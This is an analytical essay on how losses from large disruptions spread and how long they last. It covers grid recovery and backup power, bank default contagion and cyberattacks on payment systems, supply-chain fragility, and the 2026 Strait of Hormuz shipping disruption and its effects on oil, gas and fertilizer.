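The average wait was about three months, but the last 7% of customers waited between six and eleven months. Many of them lived in the mountains, where crews sometimes needed helicopters to set poles and string wire. In August, the utility announced that it had reconnected everyone except a few customers in remote places. Its count excluded homes too badly damaged to receive power safely.

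The storm had brought down lines and poles all over the island, and replacements had to come by sea. Most of the generating capacity was in the south and most of the demand in the north, so crews had to rebuild long lines across the mountains before the power stations were much use. The utility had entered bankruptcy in July, after years of neglecting maintenance and losing workers. Together, these problems delayed recovery more than large transformers did.

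Help also came late. Utilities on the US mainland normally respond to a hurricane by calling in crews from other utilities under mutual-aid agreements, often before the storm arrives. Puerto Rico's utility instead gave a contract worth up to $300 million to Whitefish Energy, a small Montana company, and asked for mutual aid only at the end of October, after canceling the contract. Hurricanes in Texas and Florida had already drawn on the same pool of workers and materials. The 11-month recovery shows that an outage can last most of a year even without attacks on repair crews like Russia's in Ukraine. But a richer, better-run utility on the mainland would probably have recovered much sooner from similar damage, so 11 months should not serve as a standard estimate for destroyed equipment.

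### When backup supplies run out

Essential services have backup power, but it usually lasts for much less time than Puerto Rico needed. The table gives typical US figures unless otherwise noted, but individual sites vary widely.

| Service | Typical endurance | Required or merely usual |
|---|---|---|
| Phone masts | 2 to 8 hours on batteries, longer with a generator | Usual. There is no national minimum, but California requires 72 hours in areas of high fire risk |
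| Substation controls | About 8 hours on batteries | Usual. EU rules require 24 hours at substations essential for a restart |
| Hospital generators | 1 to 4 days of fuel | Hospitals must have emergency power. Four days is a common planning figure, and there is no general rule to store that much fuel |
| Nuclear plants' emergency generators | About 7 days of fuel | Generally required by the plant's license |
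| Water pressure | About a day from elevated tanks, or minutes to hours where pumps supply customers directly | Usual. Texas requires many utilities to plan to maintain pressure in outages of over 24 hours |
| Sewage pumping | Hours before an overflow, unless there is a generator | Depends on the state and the site |
| Water treatment chemicals | 2 to 4 weeks | Usual, and recommended in some states' design standards |

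In 2007 the Federal Communications Commission tried to require most US phone masts to have eight hours of backup power, but the rule never took effect. Existing rules often require a plan or a generator but let the owner decide how much fuel to keep.

A generator can run past these limits if someone keeps delivering fuel. A region with 3,000 essential generators, each with three days of fuel, would need about 1,000 deliveries a day, starting before the first tanks are empty. The drivers need working phones and clear roads, and fuel depots need power for their pumps. Many standby generators are also meant to run for only a few days at a time, so weeks of continuous use cause breakdowns that require repairs and spare parts.

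Water service fails in stages. When pumps stop, customers keep drawing on elevated tanks until they run dry, and those on high ground lose pressure first. Low pressure can let contaminated groundwater into leaking pipes, so the utility tells people to boil their water, which is difficult without electricity. If treatment also stops, any remaining tap water may be unsafe. Toilets and firefighting also depend on water pressure.

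Substation batteries power the relays and the motors that operate the breakers. If the restart is so slow that these batteries run flat before it reaches them, crews may have to visit each site with a portable generator, which would delay the restart further. ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public phone networks.

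### What shortens recovery

If control computers fail but the equipment is intact, workers can often operate it by hand, as Ukrainian crews did after a cyberattack in 2015. This requires enough people who know the equipment and can reach it. Manual operation is less useful for solar plants and batteries, which depend on software to produce usable power.

Isolated local grids can supply a hospital or a water plant while the main grid is down. Ordinary rooftop solar systems shut off in a blackout because they can only follow a voltage set by the grid. Batteries with "grid-forming" electronics can set the voltage themselves, so they can keep a local grid running or help restart a larger one. Stockton (2025), in *Surfing the Wave*, argues that with many small sources like these, an attacker would have to disable far more targets. But if they share a software flaw, one attack could stop them in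 several regions at once. Stockton also notes that NERC's specifications for grid-forming batteries include no cybersecurity recommendations.

When physical damage is widespread, crews from elsewhere probably do the most to speed recovery. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, tens of thousands of workers came from across the United States and Canada, and most of the more than 8 million customers who had lost power got it back within two weeks. Suppose repairs in one region take 600,000 worker-days. The job would take 3,000 local workers 200 days, but only 20 days if 27,000 more workers arrived from unaffected regions.

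If ten regions suffer the same damage at once, none can send workers to the others, so each has only its own 3,000 and needs 200 days to recover. The total damage is ten times greater than when one region is hit, but the lost service is about a hundred times greater. Spare parts are limited in the same way, since a stock that covers one region's losses cannot cover ten. Past blackouts show little correlation between size and duration, but in nearly all of them an undamaged region nearby could send help.

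## Tracing losses through the financial system

Financial losses can cross oceans because banks are linked by contracts, whereas an electrical cascade stays within one synchronous area. *The Crisis* (Blanchard, 2009), a lecture by the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at the time, reports that banks from five large advanced economies had $22 trillion of claims on other countries by June 2008, up from $6.3 trillion in 2000. A financial crisis leaves factories, power lines and workers intact. It does damage because people stop lending, paying and investing, so the harm depends heavily on how soon they start again.

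### Unpaid debts

If one bank fails to repay another, the lender may be unable to repay its own debts. The standard way to work out who ends up paying what is a model that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) sets out its rules. A bank never pays more than it has, and its shareholders get nothing until it has paid its debts in full. If it falls short, it divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each of them. Its payment is therefore

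pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is what bank i pays, Lᵢ is the total it owes, eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, and πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. Each bank's payment depends on the others', so one has to solve for all the payments together.

Suppose bank A owes 100 to bank B, B owes 100 to bank C, and C owes 20 to A and 80 to its depositors. A also has assets of 90 outside the network, B has 10 and C has 20. All three can pay their debts, which would leave A and B with 10 each and C with 20. This surplus of assets over debts is a bank's capital. Now suppose A loses 50 of its outside assets.

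*A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) describes Eisenberg and Noe's method for calculating what each bank pays. The method starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, identifies the banks that can't, recalculates the payments with those banks in default, and repeats until no more banks default.

| Banks in default | A pays | B pays | C pays | Next bank to fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
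| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | A, which has only 60 |
| A | 60 | 100 | 100 | B, which has only 70 |
| A and B | 60 | 70 | 100 | C, which has only 90 |
| A, B and C | 57.5 | 67.5 | 87.5 | None |

All three banks fail, although B and C had no part in A's bad investment. The total loss is still 50, of which shareholders bear 40 and depositors 10. The unpaid debts add up to 87.5, but that sum counts some of the same money more than once as the loss passes along the chain. In this model, a chain of defaults redistributes a loss without increasing it. The loss grows only if something destroys more value along the way. If each bankruptcy costs another 10 in legal fees and hurried sales, the depositors lose 40 and the total loss rises to 80, an amplification factor of 1.6.

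In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young similarly found that, for networks in general, links between banks add little to expected losses unless the banks differ greatly in size and rely heavily on borrowing from each other. In their 2014 version, which uses data on European banks, they stress that other mechanisms can enlarge a shock much more. These include bankruptcy costs and the fall in a loan's market value when people start to doubt the borrower. That fall can hurt the lender long before anyone defaults.

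A small expected loss can still include a small chance of a very large one. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, call financial systems "robust-yet-fragile" because contagion is unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 4% of its assets and has lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal amounts. If it has four borrowers and one defaults without repaying anything, the bank loses 5% of its assets and fails. With twenty borrowers, each default costs it only 1%, so it can survive three. But if a quarter of all banks fail, about five of its twenty borrowers will be among them, and it fails too. Most of the remaining banks are in the same position and fail at about the same time.

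Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) also found that spreading debts more evenly makes the system safer when shocks are few and small, but that past a certain point the dense links spread the damage. A record of surviving past shocks is therefore weak evidence of safety. Gai and Kapadia warned that such a record was unlikely to be a reliable guide in a March 2007 draft of *Contagion in Financial Networks*, months before the financial crisis began.

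### Forced sales and runs

Banks have to keep their capital at or above a certain fraction of their assets, and this can turn a small loss into large sales. For example, if a bank with assets of 100, capital of 5 and a required ratio of 5% loses 1, it has assets of 99 and capital of 4, which supports assets of only 80. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to sell 19. If those sales push down the price of its assets by 1%, another bank with the same assets, capital and required ratio also loses 1 and has to sell 19, and the price falls again. A bank with the same assets but capital of 10 and a required ratio of 10% would have to sell only 9 after the same loss.

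Unlike a default chain, forced sales can harm banks that have never dealt with each other, if they own similar assets. The harm is worse when outsiders can't tell what the assets are worth, because few will then buy them except at a very low price.

A bank may also have to sell assets because it loses its funding. Deposit insurance now gives most ordinary depositors in rich countries little reason to panic, but banks also borrow large sums in money markets for short periods, sometimes overnight. As Blanchard explains, a modern run happens when these lenders refuse to renew their loans. A run can start without any initial loss. If lenders expect a bank to fail, they stop lending, the bank has to sell assets at low prices, and the losses on those sales make it fail. Runs are especially relevant to attacks because an attacker might start one without destroying anything of value.

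Loss of confidence can spread a run to sound banks. Until September 2008, investors assumed that the US government would not let a large bank fail. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the extra interest that banks charged each other for three-month loans jumped. Banks also lent to each other for shorter periods and tried to keep more cash, which left less for everyone else.

### The crisis of 2007–09

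In October 2007, estimated losses on US subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with weak credit) and related securities were about $250 billion. In a November 2008 lecture, Blanchard compared this with the IMF's forecasts of how far world output would fall below its trend. The forecast shortfall totalled $4.7 trillion, which *The Perfect Storm* (2009), the IMF's summary of the lecture in *Finance & Development*, dates to 2008 to 2015. That implies an amplification factor of about 20. World stock markets had also lost $26.4 trillion, but adding this to the lost output would count some losses twice, because share prices partly reflect expected losses in output.

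The $4.7 trillion figure was an early forecast, and the final loss was probably much larger because output in many rich countries stayed below its old trend for years. The loss may well have passed $10 trillion, the level at which Bostrom and Ćirković would count it as a global catastrophe. That is a good reason to count financial losses and deaths separately, since the crisis came nowhere near killing 10 million people directly.

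As with the transformer near Granada, much of the amplification came from the state of the system before the trigger. Blanchard lists four weaknesses: investors had underestimated risk, few people could value the new securities, banks had become closely connected, and banks had very little capital. Specialist bond insurers were also thinly capitalized, with $34 billion to back more than $3 trillion of insurance, or about 1%. Many different shocks could probably have set off a crisis under these conditions.

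The factor of 20 is also too high because $250 billion understates the trigger. House prices fell across most of the US, which hurt builders and made homeowners poorer, and this would have reduced output even if no bank had failed. Economists also chose this shock to study because it turned into a disaster. Blanchard mentions a larger shock that had little apparent effect on economic activity, the enormous rise in oil prices between the early 2000s and mid-2008.

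Even if the financial system multiplied direct losses by 20, an attack would have to destroy $500 billion directly to cause $10 trillion of damage. No bounded attack is likely to do that. An attacker would instead have to start a run or stop payments, and the eventual harm from either is hard to predict from the direct loss.

### Cyberattacks on payments

Brookings, a US research institution, points out that attackers are not necessarily after money, and that some may want to harm the whole financial system.

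Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, simulated an attack using a year of real payments from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018. The five most active banks sent nearly half of this. In the simulation, one of the five cannot send payments for a full day. It still receives them, because Fedwire acts on the sender's instructions even if the recipient's computers are down. Money piles up at the attacked bank while other banks, which keep paying as usual, run short. The researchers count a bank as impaired if its reserves (its balance at the Federal Reserve) end the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days.

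On average, the attack impaired 6% of banks, but these held 38% of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The share of assets is high because the largest banks mostly pay each other. The published version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the average to 31% of the network.

An impaired bank has not failed, and may still have enough reserves to pay everyone. The researchers also tested what would happen if the missing payments never arrived and other banks had to record them as losses. For a bank at the 95th percentile, the loss was 37% of its main capital. That would be serious, but most impaired banks would survive it.

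The disruption in the simulation is worse if other banks react. In one version, a bank stops sending payments once its outflows exceed its inflows by more than they had at any moment that year. This raises the number of impaired banks only slightly, but the unmade payments, including the attacked bank's own, can total more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. The lost output would be much smaller than this total, because wholesale payments are far larger than GDP and most of the missing ones are transfers between banks. Delaying such a transfer does not reduce output by the same amount, and often may not reduce it at all.

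As with blackouts, a longer outage does more damage. If the bank stays offline, the combined shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth, by which time 37% of banks have run out of reserves. These figures assume that other banks keep paying and the authorities do nothing for a week, and neither is realistic.

Real attacks have done less damage, partly because people found workarounds. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied a cyberattack that disabled a technology company for several days. The banks it served had trouble sending payments, but their backup plans and the company's own reduced the effect by more than half. The disruption spread to banks with no direct exposure to the attack, which ran short of money and had to borrow or use their reserves. Being able to send payments after hours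 helped prevent further contagion.

On November 8, 2023, the US securities arm of China's largest bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), discovered that ransomware had encrypted its data, leaving it unable to settle customers' trades in US Treasury bonds. Fortune (2023) reports that traders sent their business to other firms, and that a messenger carried settlement data to ICBC on a USB drive. The unsettled trades left the firm owing $9 billion to the US bank BNY Mellon, and its Chinese parent injected capital to help pay, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. The disruption spread little beyond ICBC's customers and trading partners, but the firm was far smaller than the banks in the Federal Reserve simulation and had a very rich parent.

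The largest published estimate comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In their scenario, a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. Lost output over five years ranges from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three versions of the scenario, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Only the worst version would clearly pass the $10 trillion threshold, and even that loss would be about 3% of world output over the five years.

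Lloyd's puts the probability of the worst version at 0.12% and of the mildest at 3.32%. It describes these as chances over the next five years, but also as 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-30-year events. The second description implies annual chances, which would make the five-year risk nearly five times higher. The probabilities are judgments about something that has never happened. Even the mildest version would cost nearly half as much as the IMF's 2008 forecast for the financial crisis, which seems a lot for an attack on one payments system unless the system stayed down for weeks or the attack set off a run.

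### AI and the speed of a crisis

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF staff note from June 2026, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues expect AI to mainly affect the scale of attacks. AI can help attackers find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it at many institutions almost simultaneously. Several large banks might then stop paying on the same day, whereas the main scenario in the Federal Reserve simulation assumes that only one does. The note also cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to others, 65% less than a year before. This leaves a bank very little time to decide whether to disconnect from a payments system.

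Central banks are also trying to measure the risk. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, February 2026), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed an index of the US financial system's vulnerability to cyberattack. The index uses data about thousands of financial and technology firms.

AI could also speed up bank runs, although they are already very fast. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank used phones and online banking to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on March 9, 2023. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank. If customers let AI assistants move their money, withdrawals might take minutes, and assistants built on the same model might all react to the same rumor. Adrian and colleagues warn that coordinated disinformation and impersonation could increase herding when markets are already under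 stress. An attacker might therefore combine a small, real outage with false reports that a bank is insolvent.

Faster withdrawals would leave less time to rescue a sound bank, though they would not change the outcome for a bank that was already certain to fail. Silicon Valley Bank struggled to move collateral to the Federal Reserve quickly enough to borrow against it. In a run that took an hour, a bank would have almost no chance of doing so unless it had prepared in advance.

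Automated trading has already produced very rapid crashes. On May 6, 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, listed "market correlations" among the risks of AI in 2024, according to the IMF note. If many firms use similar models, they may all try to sell at once. The Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which includes private firms, is a forum for studying how AI might accelerate contagion between markets. So far, the evidence is much stronger for a risk of brief, violent price moves than for a risk of lasting economic damage from them.

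### Stopping the losses

Central-bank lending is the strongest defense against a shortage of cash. A bank with sound loans can borrow against them instead of selling them at a low price. Unlike a stock of spare transformers, a central bank's supply of its own currency cannot run out. Covering the $1 trillion shortfall in the five-day simulation would have required the Federal Reserve to expand its balance sheet by over 20% in 2018. In 2020, the Federal Reserve expanded its balance sheet by about $3 trillion in roughly three months. Foreign banks that owe dollars are harder to help, because their own central banks cannot create dollars. In 2008, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, which passed them on to banks, but a future US government could refuse to provide such loans.

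Trading halts interrupt a spiral of falling prices. In the 2010 crash, a five-second pause in one futures market stopped the fall. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index drops by 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. A halt gives buyers time to appear and firms time to check whether a price or a news report is false. But it does not make lenders renew their loans, and a fund that needs cash cannot raise it by selling shares during the halt.

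Authorities can also give banks more time to pay. They can keep payment systems open late, temporarily relax rules on how much cash a bank must hold, or close all banks for a few days, as President Franklin Roosevelt did in March 1933. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest a bank holiday for attacks that damage systems or data, since lending alone would not repair them. A delay gives late payments time to arrive, which eases a shortage of cash, and gives staff time to find errors in corrupted data. But households need to buy food and firms need to pay wages, so a delay works for days rather than weeks.

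Corrupted data is the harder problem. A central bank can put more money in a bank's account, but if the bank no longer knows what each customer owns, it can't tell whom to pay. The bank has to rebuild its records from backups and the records of the firms it deals with. This takes longer if nobody notices the corruption at first, because recent backups will contain the same errors. Eisenbach and colleagues cite an average of more than half a year for financial firms to identify a breach, although customers would probably notice wrong balances much sooner than stolen data.

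After staff find false records, they still have to reverse them. After the 2010 crash, exchanges canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Payments are harder to reverse. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank that sends money to the wrong account has to persuade the recipient to return it. In 2016, thieves used fraudulent messages to move over $100 million out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and most of what reached the Philippines was never recovered.

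ICBC's US arm could resume much of its business within days, partly because other firms still had accurate records of their trades with it. But its own books were not up to date until March 2024, four months after the attack, according to Banking Dive's account of findings by the US securities regulator. If an attack corrupted the records of several large banks at once, each would have far fewer reliable records to check its own against.

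## Tracing losses through supply chains and shipping chokepoints

A central bank can create money for a bank that runs short, but it can't create diesel or sulfur. A factory that runs out of a material has to find another supplier, use a substitute, or produce less. If it produces less, its customers may face the same choice. Supply links cross borders as easily as debts do. Losses also spread through prices, so a tanker that never leaves port can raise fuel prices on another continent.

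### The cost of a missing input

Economists often start from a rule that Charles Hulten derived in 1978. For a small loss,

share of GDP lost ≈ (sales of the input ÷ GDP) × fraction of the input lost

If an input's sales equal 2% of GDP and a tenth of the supply disappears, GDP falls by about 2% × 10% = 0.2%. The reasoning is that firms buy an input until one more unit would be worth only its price. When they lose a little of the supply, they give up its least valuable uses first, so the price is a fair measure of the value of each lost unit.

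Hulten's rule fails for large losses. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so the rule would put the cost of a year without any electricity at the same amount, which is clearly far too low.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi explained in 2019 that the rule leaves out how hard it is to substitute another source, material or method for a lost input. If substitution is hard, buyers bid against each other for what remains, and the price rises by a larger percentage than the quantity falls. The input then takes up a larger share of spending, and each further unit lost does more damage than the one before. A better estimate uses the average of the input's share before and after the loss. If the share rises from 2% to 6% when a tenth of the supply disappears, the loss is about 0.4% of GDP, rather than the 0.2% given by the rule. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that such effects almost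 triple the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

Economists measure how easy substitution is by its elasticity, σ. If σ is 0.2, a 1% rise in an input's price relative to other inputs makes firms use 0.2% less of it relative to them. In a standard model, output as a fraction of its normal level is

Y = [(1 − s) + s · x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where s is the input's normal share of GDP and x is the fraction still available. The table applies this to an input with a share of 2%.

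| Ease of substitution | GDP lost if 10% of the input disappears | GDP lost if 50% disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's rule | 0.2% | 1% |
| σ = 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.3% | 6% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.3% | 24% |
| σ = 0 (no substitution) | 10% | 50% |

Hulten's rule is roughly right for a 10% loss unless substitution is completely impossible, but the effect of a 50% loss on output could be almost any size, depending on the elasticity of substitution. That elasticity changes over time. A factory may have no alternative this week, several expensive ones in three months, and a redesigned product in two years. Planners who bombed ball-bearing plants in the Second World War were looking for an input that the enemy could not replace in time.

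### Japan in 2011 and Germany in 2022

The earthquake and tsunami that hit northeastern Japan in March 2011 struck some firms and spared their trading partners elsewhere, so economists could see unusually clearly how losses spread between firms. Vasco Carvalho and three colleagues used records of which Japanese firms bought from which. They found that sales growth fell at the customers and suppliers of firms in the disaster area, and at firms further along the chain. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points.

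The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, so the loss of national output was large for a regional disaster, but it was still only about $30 billion, compared with more than $200 billion of damage to buildings and equipment. Some industries did far worse than average. Japanese car production in April 2011 was about 60% lower than a year earlier, partly because carmakers could not get certain electronic parts. Production mostly recovered within months.

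Germany's dependence on Russian gas tested the same question with a single input. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports before invading Ukraine in 2022, and industry leaders warned that an abrupt stop would be ruinous. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. In March 2022, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, including Baqaee, forecast that a stop would cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations irresponsible.

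Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June and ended them around the start of September. Germany bought more gas from other countries and cut its own consumption by about a fifth. Output fell sharply in the most energy-intensive industries, but total industrial production barely declined, partly because firms could import products such as ammonia instead of making them. The country had a mild recession that winter.

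The economists' forecast was much closer than the industrialists', although Germany never faced quite the shock the economists had modeled. Gas kept flowing for months after their forecast, which gave the country time to fill its storage. The winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to protect households and firms. Germany could also outbid other countries for shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Pakistan and Bangladesh could not match European prices, and both had power cuts that year.

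### Firms that are hard to replace

Japan lost a region and Germany lost a fuel, but an attacker with limited means would more likely hit a single company. Most companies matter very little to a national economy. To find the exceptions, *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used tax records to map the trade between 91,595 Hungarian companies in 2017, then simulated the failure of each in turn.

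In the main version of the model, a manufacturer's output depends on its scarcest essential input. A tire maker with half its usual rubber makes half as many tires, no matter how much it has of everything else. It can do without consultants for a while, so the model treats their services as non-essential. When a company fails, its customers run short and its suppliers lose orders, and the simulation follows both effects through the network.

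Failure affected less than 1% of national output for 99.8% of the companies, but about 23% for 32 of them. These 32 are fragile nodes, parts of a network whose loss disrupts far more than their size suggests. They included both large and small companies. About two thirds belonged to a tightly linked core in which the failure of any one brought down the rest, and the others supplied that core.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. In the model, nobody takes over the failed company's business, although suppliers with a small market share are easier to replace. Companies cannot use different materials or buy new machines, and each makes only one product, which Diem and colleagues infer from its industry code. The group of extremely risky companies disappeared when they assumed instead that every input could be partly replaced. When they assumed that every input was essential, 66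 companies could each affect about 42% of output.

Their figures are therefore best read as estimates for the first days or weeks, before anyone has had time to adapt. This makes them compatible with what happened in Germany, where adaptation took months. Buying from several suppliers helps but may not remove the problem. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) finds that an economy that makes complex products can still be severely fragile when firms are free to use several suppliers.

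### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A chokepoint is a place or firm through which a large share of a trade must pass. The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The largest test of a chokepoint in modern times came after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on February 28, 2026, when shipping through the strait almost stopped.

The table shows what normally passed through, using 2025 figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of oil-importing countries. Most of the figures are from the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. The figure for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a mixture of propane and butane, is from an IEA newsletter that KeyFacts Energy republished.

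| Cargo | Share of world trade | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and oil products | About 25% of seaborne trade | Transport, chemicals |
| LNG | Almost 20% | Power, heating, making fertilizer |
| LPG | 30% of seaborne exports | Cooking, chemicals |
| Urea | More than 30% | Nitrogen fertilizer |
| Ammonia and phosphate | About 20% | Fertilizer |
| Sulfur | About half of seaborne trade | Sulfuric acid for fertilizer and metal refining |

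About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. From March to May the average was 2.7 million, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). In April, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, put the world's loss at about 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the 1970s oil crises (Fortune, 2026). The difference is smaller as a share of consumption, at around 12% now compared with 8 or 9% then, because the world uses much more oil today.

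By November the cumulative loss had reached 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic meters of gas, according to IEA figures reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). That much oil would supply the world for about four weeks.

The price of physical North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than double its level before the war. Futures, which are contracts for later delivery, rose less, peaking at a little over 60% above their earlier level, presumably because traders expected the shortage to ease. Diesel rose the most, passing $200 a barrel. The war had closed refineries around the Gulf as well as the route out of it, while Ukrainian attacks were reducing diesel exports from Russia, the most obvious replacement source.

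### How the oil market covered the gap

The strait carried about 17 million barrels a day less in the spring than before the war, but world demand in the second quarter was just under 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia made up for some of the loss by sending more crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, where its exports rose by over 3 million barrels a day. Companies and governments drew 3.8 million barrels a day from storage, and producers in the United States, Brazil and elsewhere raised output. Before the war, the IEA had also expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026, and losing that surplus did no immediate harm.

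Part of this was luck, because oil in storage had grown to 8.2 billion barrels and China had spent months buying more than it needed. Between February and May, China cut its crude imports by 40%, which left more for other buyers. If the strait had closed when stocks were low, prices would probably have risen higher and demand would have had to fall further.

IEA members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Within two weeks of the start of the war, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. But if losses were 13 million barrels a day, as Birol estimated, this would cover only 31 days. Stocks are useful mainly because they give other kinds of substitution time to start.

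Gas had no other way out of the Gulf. An attack on March 2 also shut Qatar's main export plant, and the IEA estimated the combined loss from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates at more than 2 billion cubic meters a week. Plants in other regions replaced about three quarters of the lost supply. The agency projects a cumulative shortfall of around 140 billion cubic meters between 2026 and 2030, because the damage will also delay new production.

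The strait has partly reopened since the spring. Traffic recovered after a provisional peace agreement in June, then fell again when fighting resumed in July. In October the strait carried 11.8 million barrels of oil a day, about 60% of normal, according to Waters in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*. Exports from the Gulf by all routes were 26% below their earlier level. World supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and stocks grew by 52 million barrels that month.

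Ship-tracking reports make the disruption sound much worse. On December 3, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) counted only ships that broadcast their position. Many tankers cross with their transponders off (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*), so visible traffic greatly understates the flow of oil. An estimate published in early December still put that flow at 10 to 12 million barrels a day.

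### Who can close a chokepoint

The closure of the strait was not the result of a bounded attack. *Accelerating the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, attributes the closure to the US and Israeli conflict with Iran. Iran is a state with a coastline on the strait, and it has kept up its attacks for nine months. US forces have been blockading Iranian oil exports, so the US caused part of the lost trade.

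Still, Iran did not need to sink many ships. The British maritime security agency recorded 106 incidents between February and November 20. At the prewar rate of about 138 ships a day, more than 36,000 would have used the strait in that period, or roughly 350 for every incident. Most of the traffic was lost because shipowners, insurers and crews decided not to take the risk. Their caution strongly amplifies an attack, and a smaller attacker might hope to exploit it, but it lasts only as long as the threat is believable. An attacker who strikes once and cannot strike again will probably keep ships away for days or weeks, and navies can escort them in the meantime.

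Smaller disruptions elsewhere fit this pattern. In March 2021, a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and held up several hundred vessels, but crews freed it after six days. From late 2023, the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with weapons few other non-state groups have. Traffic through the canal fell by about half within a few months. Most ships that avoided the canal went around Africa, which added ten days or more to the voyage and raised freight costs, but the goods still arrived. The Persian Gulf has no such detour by sea, so closing Hormuz did much more damage.

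### The effect on world output

The world economy kept growing through all this. In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Its July forecast was 3.0%. The October forecast assumes an average oil price of $95.74 for the year (IMF, 2026, *World Economic Outlook*).

The difference of 0.4 points understates how much the war slowed growth, because investment in AI raised growth at the same time. Spending on data centers and chips lifted the forecasts for countries that build AI systems and for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand. The headline figure does not show how much lower world growth would have been without that spending.

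Before the war, oil sales came to a little over 2% of world output, and the IEA expects supply in 2026 to average about 4.5% less than in 2025. By Hulten's rule, which multiplies these two figures, the missing oil should reduce world output by roughly 0.1%. The actual loss is surely higher, since the war also interrupted gas and fertilizer supplies, damaged plants in the Gulf, and raised inflation. But oil's small share of world output, together with substitution, helps explain why the largest oil disruption in history did not cause a global recession.

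World output is around $115 trillion a year, so 0.4% of it is about $460 billion. Even if the true loss were three times as large, it would be about $1.4 trillion, far below the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. To reach that threshold in one year, the disruption would have had to destroy nearly 9% of world output. This is strong evidence that a bounded attacker could not cause a global economic catastrophe by closing one shipping route. It is weaker evidence about an attack on a manufactured input that only one or two firms can make, because no war has disrupted the supply of such an input on a comparable scale.

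Much of the cost to buyers doesn't appear in these totals. If oil costs $25 a barrel more for a year, buyers of 100 million barrels a day pay about $900 billion extra. Most of that goes to oil producers, including many far from the Gulf. It is largely a transfer rather than a loss of world output, but a country that imports all its oil becomes poorer.

### Fertilizer and food

Disruption in the strait affects food prices mainly through fertilizer. Factories turn natural gas into ammonia and then into urea, which supplies crops with nitrogen. They also use sulfuric acid, made from sulfur, to turn phosphate rock into fertilizer. A shortage of gas or sulfur therefore causes a shortage of fertilizer, which may reduce harvests some months later. Later sections consider how many people farming could feed without any industrial inputs, a far more severe loss than the 2026 shortage of some inputs.

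Timing makes fertilizer harder to replace than oil. IFDC, a nonprofit that works on fertilizer in poor countries, points out in *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026) that stocks are usually small and farmers need deliveries before planting. Fertilizer that arrives two months late may be useless until the next crop, whereas crude oil delayed that long is still useful. In June, IFDC predicted lower harvests and tighter food supplies well into 2027.

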